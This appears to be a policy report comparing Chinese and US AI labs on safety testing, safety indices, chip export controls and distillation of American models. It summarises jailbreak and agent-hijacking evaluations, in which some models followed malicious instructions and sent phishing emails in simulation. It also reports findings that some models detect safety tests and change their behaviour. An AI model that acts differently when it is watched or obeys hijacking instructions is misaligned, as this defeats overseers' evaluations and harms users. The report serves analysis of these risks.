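Chinese labs publish less about safety than the leading American labs, and testers usually find Chinese models easier to misuse. But the leading labs are not typical of American labs. On the main independent safety index, Meta and xAI score much lower than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and xAI scores below two of the three Chinese companies.

### Anthropic's figures and their sources

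In *2028*, Anthropic says that Chinese researchers are increasingly worried about safety but that their labs' practices haven't caught up with American ones. It reports that, as of 2025, only three of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It also cites a test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic says an independent study from April 2026 found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse CBRN requests far more often than American frontier models.

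The figure of three in 13 is based on publications, and a lab can test a model without publishing the results. Anthropic doesn't name the 13 labs. CAICT, a research institute affiliated with the Chinese government, released test results for 15 models from three companies in July 2025. It has found high risks in Chinese models but didn't name the models in most of its results, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, which translates Chinese writing on AI. Officials may therefore know which models are riskiest without customers knowing.

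The 94% comes from CAISI's September 2025 comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. CAISI tested openly malicious requests with a common jailbreaking technique, which uses a prompt designed to make a model ignore its safeguards. R1-0528 was the most secure of the DeepSeek models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times more likely than those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

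TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines instead of using the company's online service. The online service might block more requests, but anyone who downloads the model gets the same version CAISI tested.

Anthropic gives no refusal rates for Kimi K2.5, so the size of that difference is unclear. Refusal rates also measure only whether a model answers, not whether the answer is correct, and a wrong answer about a weapon could be useless to the person who asked.

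### Newer models

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reported better results for GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026. The model refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. None of the public hijacking attacks worked on it, although American closed models resisted for longer when CAISI developed attacks for each model.

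GLM-5.2 refused less often when a request didn't state a harmful purpose. CAISI gave it ten agent tasks that involved writing working exploits for software flaws, and it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions far more often than the American models tested, though less often than other Chinese models.

Results for the other Chinese labs are mostly worse. *Security Stress Test*, a study of DeepSeek V4 Pro, found that the model refused every harmful request made directly but that low-skill attackers got past its safeguards at least 98% of the time. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. That test doesn't show how American models would have responded with their filters on, because the testers had switched them off to measure the models' capabilities.

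American safeguards also fail. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that sophisticated attackers could still get past models' safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts.

Refusal tests may also overstate how carefully a model behaves in ordinary use. Neo Research, a Singapore lab, found that several Chinese models could detect tests and changed their behaviour, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

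### Chinese rules and promises

China's binding rules on generative AI mainly concern the content that services provide to the public. Developers must register their services, and ChinAI's *Abandoned?* mentions 3,739 generative AI tools on the national register in 2025. A newer regulation bans services that offer minors a virtual partner or family member, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* by Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety.

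Chinese regulations have clearly influenced the country's models. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Moonshot can evidently control its model's answers when regulators require it.

No comparable rule requires Chinese developers to test for catastrophic risks. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law promises better risk monitoring but creates no new duties for AI developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Guidance has developed faster than binding rules. In September 2025 China's main AI standards body published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which added CBRN misuse to the party's long-standing concern with political content (Sheehan and Singer 2025). The body had published version 3.0 by September 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*,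 and that month China's AI regulator warned about loss of control and biological risks.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, developers from several countries voluntarily promised to set limits on the risks they would accept and explain how they would stay within them. Zhipu was the only Chinese frontier company to sign, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed similar domestic commitments.

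Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) report in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that by October 2025 none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. They also say that DeepSeek was missing from a second round of Chinese commitments in July 2025. A reader disputes this in a comment, saying that the second round was only a plan for future work and that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they were carrying out the first round.

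The most detailed Chinese safety plan is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025 by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research lab, and Concordia AI. It sets out how a developer should identify and monitor severe risks. The two organizations published it with an analysis of the risks from Chinese and foreign models, and the laboratory used testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute. The framework shows that people in China know how to do this work, but it doesn't bind DeepSeek or Alibaba, and neither company has published a full framework of its own.

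China also has a national AI safety body, launched in February 2025. Elmgren and his co-authors found that it had no dedicated staff or budget of its own that October, and that it worked mainly on diplomacy.

### Grades on one scale

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts, including one from Beijing, assigned the grades based on evidence available by 3 June 2026. The highest possible score is 4.3.

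| Company | Country | Overall grade | Score | Testing for dangers | Safety framework | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | US | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | US | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | US | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | C- |
| Alibaba | China | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | C- |
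| xAI | US | F | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

All three Chinese companies failed on testing for dangers, which supports Anthropic's complaint about unpublished evaluations. They got better grades for current harms, a category that includes benchmark results, privacy and serious incidents. Zhipu and Alibaba scored higher than Meta in that category. The highest grade any company got for its plans to prevent a catastrophe was D+.

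The index favours companies that publish a lot. It relies on public documents and a survey, which Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not return. A lab that tests carefully but discloses little would get a lower grade than its work deserved. The index also leaves out Moonshot, ByteDance, Tencent and MiniMax, so its three Chinese grades may not be typical of Chinese labs.

### Why open weights matter here

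The developer of a closed model usually trains it to refuse dangerous requests and runs separate filters on its inputs and outputs. People who download an open-weight model can run it without the filters and remove the trained refusals. CAISI's testers used only prompts and did not alter GLM-5.2, so CAISI treats its results as a minimum estimate of how easily someone could misuse the model.

A developer can't recall an open release. Within three weeks of its release, 26 other companies were selling Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash. If Zhipu found a dangerous flaw in the model, it could publish a corrected version, but it couldn't make those companies switch, and it couldn't reach people running private copies. Anthropic, by contrast, could correct Claude on its own servers and close the account of anyone who had misused it.

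On the other hand, outsiders can inspect an open model. The January edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that published weights help researchers study safety and find flaws. CAISI, for example, tested GLM-5.2 on its own servers without asking Zhipu for access. Outsiders who test a closed model need the developer's cooperation.

The argument for inspection is persuasive for hidden flaws but weaker for deliberate misuse. If researchers find that a model is easy to hijack, a hospital will want the corrected version, but a criminal will keep using the old one.

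The same report describes broad agreement that people should judge an open release by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what is already available. A new open model adds less danger if criminals can already get the same help by jailbreaking a closed one. Defenders may also have had time to prepare. For example, Firefox's developers used Claude Mythos Preview to fix bugs before any open-weight model had similar abilities. But a closed model's developer can notice an attack and cut off the user, while there may be nobody monitoring a private copy of an open model.

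In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so the result applies only to small, badly protected organisations. Beijing allowed the model's open release but may later introduce different rules for different tiers of open model, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*.

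American companies also defend open weights. In July 2026, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI, asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on open-weight models, Froman and McGuire report. Anthropic, which sells closed models, did not sign, though Amodei said it had never advocated a ban. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that better technical safeguards, new standards and preparation by society could make open models safer. Developers may have little reason to do this work unprompted. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) suggests they currently have few incentives to be open about how they manage risks.

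### Does being behind cause the difference?

The American and European companies outside the top three (Meta, xAI and Mistral) average 0.77 on the safety index, about the same as the three Chinese companies, which average 0.74. The three leaders, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, average 2.32. This fits the idea that being behind makes labs careless, but it doesn't prove that a lead makes them careful, because all three leaders had founders who worried about advanced AI before they had a lead.

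Chinese labs have fewer chips and people than US labs. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) say in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that the shortage of computing power affects safety evaluation as well as training. But some tests are cheap to run. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 could use at most 100 million tokens per attempt. At the $3 per million tokens that McGuire says Moonshot charges, ten full attempts would cost about $3,000. Designing a test takes far more skilled work than running one, but a lab can reuse tests that others have built, as Shanghai AI Laboratory did with the British software.

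A shortage of resources is probably a better explanation for why Chinese labs run fewer difficult tests than for why they publish so little. Publishing a whistleblowing policy requires hardly any computing power, and xAI still received an F, although Epoch AI believes it has more computing capacity than any Chinese developer.

In theory, pressure to catch up could plausibly weaken safety practice, since in some race models the country behind gambles on unsafe systems. The evidence from companies is mixed. The December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* credited both Meta and xAI with progress on their safety frameworks. In the next edition, Meta's overall grade rose from D to D+, while xAI's fell from D to F. Both companies were trying to catch up, so pressure alone can't explain why their grades moved in opposite directions. The leaders also feel pressure. According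 to the 2026 index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

Some Chinese experts may think that today's models aren't dangerous enough to need more precautions. A major state-affiliated think tank gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. If labs share this view, they will probably become more careful as their models improve, and there are signs of that. In autumn 2026, Concordia AI reported that Zhipu had released GLM-5.3 in stages, that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Moonshot was restricting the use of Kimi for hacking.

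But weaker models can't explain the whole difference. CAISI found GLM-5.2's hacking skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In CAISI's safeguard and security tests, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models, which included Opus 4.6. Hacking skill isn't the same as knowledge of biology, but the comparison suggests that Zhipu set a lower standard for a model of roughly similar ability.

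Regulatory priorities explain more of the pattern. Chinese labs put work into political censorship, which the state enforces, and publish little about catastrophic risks, which the state mostly addresses through guidance. The index's reviewers said that the grades of all three Chinese companies largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. All five American companies published or updated safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. But a law doesn't guarantee good practice, since Mistral is based in the EU and still failed on its framework.

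This explanation also suggests that Chinese labs' safety practice could change even if the gap doesn't. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* argues that China could copy California, New York and the EU by requiring frontier developers to publish safety policies, test new models for dangerous capabilities and take precautions if they find them. Chinese regulators already enforce much more demanding rules on content, so they have the staff and authority to enforce these requirements.

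## What chip export controls have done to the gap

Export controls have left Chinese labs with far less computing power than their American rivals and have probably lengthened the American lead by a few months. The exact number is unknown because the measured gap reflects much more than the chip rules. Until November 2026, Chinese labs could rent many of the same chips abroad, and they were also learning from American models.

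### How a shortage of chips slows a lab

A lab has to divide its chips among training, experiments and serving customers. Suppose it has 10,000 chips and uses 6,000 of them to serve customers, and then customer demand doubles. It now needs 12,000 chips for customers alone. If it can't get more, it has to turn some customers away and lose revenue, or stop training and still turn some away.

Zhipu ran into this problem in February 2026. Demand for its models rose tenfold after it released GLM-5, and within about a week it had used up its spare computing power and stopped selling Coding Plan, one of its main products, according to *“偷传数据”风波背后，智谱30亿ARR成色几何？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Money wasn't the immediate obstacle. At the end of August Zhipu still had HK$20.4 billion (about $2.6 billion) from its July share sale, but it raised another $5 billion in September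 to expand its computing capacity.

Other Chinese companies had the same trouble. Chinese demand for AI computing grew by 417% in the year to early 2026, while usable supply grew by 128%, according to figures from CAICT, a state-affiliated research institute, cited by Huxiu. If supply had matched demand at the start of that year, it would have covered only 44% of demand by the end. But the controls can't be the whole explanation, because American companies are short of chips too. Amazon doesn't expect to be able to meet its customers' demand for computing power this year or next, according to 80,000 Hours.

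Chip quality matters as well as quantity. A lab splits a large training run across thousands of chips, which constantly exchange results. With slower chips, the lab needs more chips, electricity and cabling, and each chip spends more of its time waiting for results from the others.

### The rules after November 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes the controls, says they aim to restrict China's ability to buy or make advanced chips. The November rule added limits on renting them.

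| How a Chinese company might get computing power | Main restriction | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Buy American chips | Every sale of an advanced chip needs a licence | Licensed sales of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, and graphics cards just below the limits |
| Make chips in China | No access to the most advanced chipmaking machines or foreign high-speed memory | Some older machines, and repairs to those already in China |
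| Rent chips abroad | A data centre needs a licence to supply more than a set amount | Smaller amounts, and computing used only for commercial recommendation systems |
| Order its own designs from a foreign factory | Certain advanced chips need a licence if Washington hasn't approved or authorised the designer | Less advanced chips |

The US export rules of October 2022 let Nvidia design chips that fell just below the performance limits. A year later the government tightened the limits and restricted sales to Chinese-owned companies overseas, as HeadTopics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO as Open-Weight AI and Chip Export Rules* recounts. In January 2026 it loosened the rules for some chips. Officials had refused almost all licences for the H200, but the Bureau of Industry and Security promised in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) to judge each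 application on its merits.

The January rule measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which combines how many calculations a chip can do per second with the precision of those calculations. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000. A chip qualifies for the easier review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The seller must also show that American customers won't have to wait, that shipments to China won't exceed half the number shipped to US customers, and that an independent American laboratory will test the chips.

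Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies applied to sell 3.4 million chips to China and the US government approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Tencent could buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000. Few of these chips seem to have arrived. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* says that suppliers had delivered none of the H200s by May and very few by July, and that Nvidia has since stopped shipping them. Beijing had told Chinese AI companies to hold off buying them, to protect its own chip industry.

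Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits, and it has never shipped one to China. The United States tightened controls on other chipmaking equipment in October 2023 and again in December 2024. Since December 2024 it has also banned sales to China of the fast memory that AI chips need.

Chinese chipmakers still need ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, and ASML earns about a third of its revenue in China. A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would press the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on DUV machines within 150 days. It could also stop ASML from servicing more than 300 machines already in China. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), two Chinese memory makers have stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion, but without servicing, the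 share of factories' chips that are usable would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) reported that the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise".

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies to data centres anywhere in the world that rent a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. The threshold is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, equal to about 750 H100s. Data centres that already supplied more than this have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American.

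National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to linked data centres as a group if they share work. A Chinese lab could still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected data centres. That would help it serve customers, but it couldn't easily combine the chips for one large training run.

The rental rule may also be open to a legal challenge. The Commerce Department used to say that its rules didn't cover selling computing power as a service, because the seller sends the customer no chips or software. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had supported a bill to give it authority over such services, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. The department now claims that its 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals, according to National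 Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

### Evidence that the controls work

80,000 Hours estimates that the United States produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China but has only about 16 times as much installed. The difference would make sense if Chinese companies get much of their computing power from American chips. 80,000 Hours expects these chips to provide about two-thirds of China's computing power by the end of 2027. Without them, China would have a third as much, and the American advantage would rise from about 16 times to about 48 times.

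Huawei can't soon replace the chips that export controls keep out of China. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei's output will be 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Memory is one obstacle. Only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips this year use Chinese-made memory, and the rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes.

The chips are also much weaker than Nvidia's. By Tom's Hardware's figures, it would take 25 of Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT chips to match one Nvidia Rubin R200's peak performance in running models. It would take only about five to match its memory bandwidth, so the size of the disadvantage depends on the task. Without equipment controls, Huawei could probably make better chips and more of them. The 4% is therefore evidence that controls on equipment and memory matter, but we can't tell from it how many Nvidia chips Chinese labs would have bought if Washington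 had let them.

Chinese executives have long complained that chips are scarce, and in 2024 DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng called the chip ban the company's main obstacle. The clearest recent example of the shortage is Moonshot, which rents the computing power it trains on and prefers foreign suppliers. One person familiar with the company told Reuters that its next flagship model, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027, The Business Times reported. Moonshot usually puts out a major release every six months, which would make K4 due in January. The company had also abandoned a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. The source said that capacity in China couldn't make up for losing access abroad.

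Zhipu's delay is weaker evidence of the export controls' effect than some headlines suggest. Reuters' source said GLM-5.5 missed its November date partly because American labs had become better at blocking distillation. The rental rule took effect too late to explain much of the delay, although it could prolong it. In September, Zhipu told analysts that its expanded capacity could support both rapid growth and research on larger models. That was either optimistic or based on foreign data centres that Zhipu may now lose.

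### How Chinese labs got round them

One smuggling network replaced the Nvidia labels on AI chips with those of an invented brand. It moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, compared with the 879,000 that Washington approved for sale. The total smuggled may be higher, because investigators know only about the smugglers they catch. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* also mentions reports that the Commerce Department ignored smuggling.

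Enforcement seems to help. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. Some of the chips that would otherwise have gone to China may have stayed in Malaysia and served Chinese customers from there.

Chinese companies got access to more restricted chips by renting them than by smuggling them, and they could rent openly. ByteDance used a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway, and Tencent rented from the American company Oracle. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers. If each held eight H100s, a common arrangement, they had about 2,400 chips, more than three times the amount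 that now requires a licence.

Some companies have both rented computing power to Chinese customers and smuggled chips into China, or are suspected of doing so. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, supplied computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, and investigators suspect it of sending Nvidia chips to China illegally, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). A customs officer can't tell from a shipment to Singapore whether the owner will rent out the chips, use them or send them on.

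These leaks show that the controls restricted Chinese labs less than their wording suggests, but not that they had no effect. Without the controls, ByteDance could have bought the same chips for its own buildings in China, and nobody would have needed to transport anything in suitcases. Chinese companies also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards for AI work in 2026, although the cards were made mainly for gaming and design. They would have had little reason to do this if they had unrestricted access to H200s.

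Another objection to the controls is that a shortage of chips made Chinese labs more efficient. DeepSeek claimed to have trained its famous model for about $6 million, not counting earlier research, while American companies were spending tens of millions. Zhipu says its more recent GLM-5.4 can match much larger models.

It is hard to know how much of this efficiency the controls caused. A lab with ten times the chips would still want to save money, and American labs also work hard on efficiency. When Chinese labs publish their methods, American labs can use them on far more chips. Efficiency can make up for part of China's chip shortage, but it would have to improve faster in China than in America to narrow the gap.

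**Chinese chips.** Critics also say the controls give China a reason to build a chip industry it would otherwise have neglected. The Dutch government fears the MATCH Act would speed up that industry's development. DeepSeek is already rewriting its software to run on Huawei chips instead of Nvidia's, and Moonshot plans to ask Chinese chipmakers whether their processors could train its models.

China wanted its own chips well before the 2022 controls. It created a national investment fund for the industry in 2014, and it discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H200 when Washington was willing to allow them. The chip controls probably gave Huawei customers who would have preferred Nvidia, and their money and technical feedback help Huawei improve. Controls on chipmaking equipment hold it back, because a chipmaker with plenty of orders still needs machines to fill them. Together, the controls may widen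 the American advantage for several years but produce a stronger Chinese competitor later. The near-term advantage matters much more to someone who expects transformative AI by 2028 than to someone who expects it in 2045.

### Nvidia's argument for selling

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, instead takes Chinese progress as evidence that the controls have failed. He says they have shut Nvidia out of the Chinese market, and that America should sell China more chips so that Chinese developers keep using American technology. His allies add that Beijing will have less reason to learn how to make advanced chips if Chinese companies can buy them (HeadTopics, *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO Under Trump Pressure*). Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, made a similar argument in January, saying that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the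 American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security statement).

The argument is reasonable for software. Developers write programs for Nvidia chips with CUDA, Nvidia's software, and moving those programs to Huawei's equivalent takes time and skilled engineers. A lab that can buy Nvidia chips may never switch. Once a lab has switched, it has less reason to return, and other Chinese developers can use the tools it built.

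The argument has two weaknesses. First, Beijing also decides whether Chinese companies depend on Nvidia, and its advice about the H200 suggests that it doesn't want them to. Second, dependence gives Washington leverage only if it is willing to cut off supplies. Nvidia wants sales to continue, so under the policy it favors, Chinese labs would get the computing power immediately, while America might never use its leverage.

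Nvidia also has an interest in selling more chips, although demand outside China already exceeds supply. If it can't sell an H200 in China, it can usually sell it to another buyer, often an American one. Sales to China therefore affect the gap more, because they often reduce America's supply as well as adding to China's. If America has 16 times as much computing power as China, moving 1% of it to China would increase China's by 16%.

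Huang resigned in November after revelations about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, which made his own position harder to separate from the policy. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November at Trump's urging. The company says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Trump said the government had found no national security problem, but three House committees were still investigating, according to Action News Jax's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. These events don't show whether Huang is right about dependence.

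### What the gap would have been without controls

Researchers whom 80,000 Hours cites estimate that computing power alone should put China about 13 months behind. The measured gap is about half that, mostly because of gains from copying American models. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months if they all count equally. For an American advantage of *R* to 1, the gap from computing power alone would then be

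13 × log(*R*) / log(16) months

The difficulty is choosing *R* for a world without controls. One rough guide is what companies spend. In Rhodium Group's projections for 2026, American spending is nearly six times China's. If Chinese companies could have turned their money into chips as easily as American ones, the calculation would look like this:

| Situation | American advantage in computing power | Gap from computing power alone |
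|---|---|---|
| No controls, computing power in proportion to spending | 6 to 1 | about 8 months |
| Controls with the leaks of recent years | 16 to 1 | 13 months |
| China loses all its American chips | 48 to 1 | about 18 months |

On these assumptions, the controls have added about five months to the gap, and perfect enforcement would eventually add another five. If scarcity also made Chinese labs twice as efficient as they would otherwise have been, that would cancel one doubling, or about three of the five months.

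This estimate could easily be wrong by several months. Tencent cut its spending because it couldn't get chips, so Chinese companies might have spent more without controls, which would make the true effect larger. But Nvidia might not have been able to meet all of that demand, which would make the effect smaller. The effect would also be smaller if the American advantage is nine-fold, as Parrack estimates, instead of 16-fold. Part of that disagreement could come from how researchers count chips in Malaysia that an American company owns and a Chinese lab uses.

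### Why the dates don't settle it

A simpler test, comparing the gap before and after the first controls in October 2022, is barely possible because OpenAI released ChatGPT only the next month and Epoch AI's estimates of the gap begin in 2023. Since then the gap has fallen from a peak of 14 months in 2024 to between four and eight months. This could mean that the controls failed, but it is also possible that China would have caught up without them.

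The controls have changed several times, although both readings treat them as one policy that began on one day. Chinese companies could buy slightly weakened Nvidia chips for the first year, and could rent much better ones until November 2026. Chips last for years, so a company could keep training on those it bought before a ban. Meanwhile, Chinese labs hired more researchers, raised more money and learned from American models. Washington tends to tighten the rules when Chinese labs look strong, so new controls may follow a narrow gap without having caused it.

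Researchers would first need to know how much computing power each Chinese lab has every quarter, and whether it bought, rented or smuggled the chips or got them from a Chinese maker. They would also need to know how much of that computing power goes to training, experiments and customers. Data on chip deliveries would be more useful than the American licence data, which record approvals. To assess the claim about self-sufficiency, researchers would need to know Huawei's output, the share of its chips that work, and how much of its memory comes from China.

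The rental rule is a better test than the events of 2022 because it should affect some labs more than others. Moonshot depends heavily on foreign data centres, DeepSeek is moving to Huawei chips, and Alibaba can produce its own. If Moonshot's releases slow sharply after February 2027 and Alibaba's don't, the loss of rented chips is probably why. If all three slow about equally, tighter defences against distillation would be a better explanation, since they affect every lab that copies American models. The test would fail if the US government granted most of the licences, or if Moonshot found enough chips in Europe before the deadline.

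## Model access bans and distillation

American labs don't sell their models in China, but Chinese labs have collected millions of answers from those models and trained on them. One estimate is that this cuts the American lead from about 13 months to 6.5, but the evidence for it is thin. In 2026 the American labs introduced defences that seem to have reduced the copying, though they have also created some problems for the labs and their honest customers.

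### Who is shut out

Companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran were already unable to use Anthropic's commercial services when the company tightened its rules in September 2025, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). OpenAI and Google don't offer ChatGPT or Gemini in mainland China either.

Those bans depended on where a customer was, so a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary could still buy access. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) added an ownership test. The company now refuses any organisation, wherever it operates, that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in a restricted region. As worded, the rule covers Volvo Cars, a Swedish carmaker whose majority owner, Geely, is based in Hangzhou. A Paris startup 20% owned by Tencent could keep using Claude, unless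 the arrangement gave Tencent control in some other way.

Anthropic's main reason for blocking sales to Chinese firms was that Chinese law can force companies to share data or help the intelligence services. It also mentioned a commercial concern, that these customers might distil Claude and compete with American firms. No other American AI company had limited sales in this way, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025), and Anthropic expected to lose some revenue. The rule did not end the copying, and Anthropic's two large disclosures about distillation both came after it.

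### What distillation can and cannot transfer

Distillation saves a lab much of the cost of trial and error. If a model solves a hard problem once in 200 attempts during reinforcement learning, its developer also pays for the 199 failures. A lab that distils can pay for one finished solution and train on that. In an example from Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

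The student model has to be large enough to learn what the teacher can do. Epoch AI compared DeepSeek's R1 with versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 trained on R1's outputs. The sizes below are the number of parameters (weights) each model uses at once. AIME and MATH contain competition mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
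| DeepSeek R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the smallest student model keeps most of its teacher's score on MATH, but it loses almost two-thirds of it on AIME. Looking only at MATH would therefore greatly overstate how well distillation works. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a lab needs several-fold across a broad range of tests, but doubts that the reduction can reach ten-fold.

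Distilled models also tend to be weaker outside the skills their developers targeted. OpenAI's "mini" models, for instance, often do badly at recalling facts. A model that has to work in many different environments usually needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning, so a Chinese lab can't entirely avoid building the systems for it.

Distillation doesn't limit how capable the finished model can be, because the lab can keep training it. In April 2026 the White House said that models built from unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always was, and gave the hacking skills of Zhipu's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample.

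### The evidence of scale

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a much larger campaign, which ChinaTalk describes.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the prompts were after |
|---|---|---|
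| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies to political questions that would pass Chinese censorship |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |
| Alibaba | 151 million | Software engineering and long tasks |

The September report counted more than 180 million messages from five Chinese firms over five months, according to Hindustan Times. Some of the increase since February may come from better detection.

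The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a lab gained. DeepSeek accounts for less than 1% of the February total, but it had Claude grade answers, and grades can steer a model's training over many attempts. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained around 100 billion tokens, but about 4 billion are enough to distil R1, so most of MiniMax's tokens may have added little.

Anthropic says it identified each lab with high confidence from technical data about the accounts, and that other companies had seen some of the same activity. Its most striking evidence is that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release in the middle of the campaign. An ordinary customer might also switch that quickly, but Anthropic says the timing of the campaign matched MiniMax's public product plans too. The post summarises this evidence but doesn't include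 the account records, so outsiders have to take much of it on trust from a company that wants a law against distillation.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI has made accusations. It told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security. The White House has also accused Moonshot of using such data to train Kimi K3.

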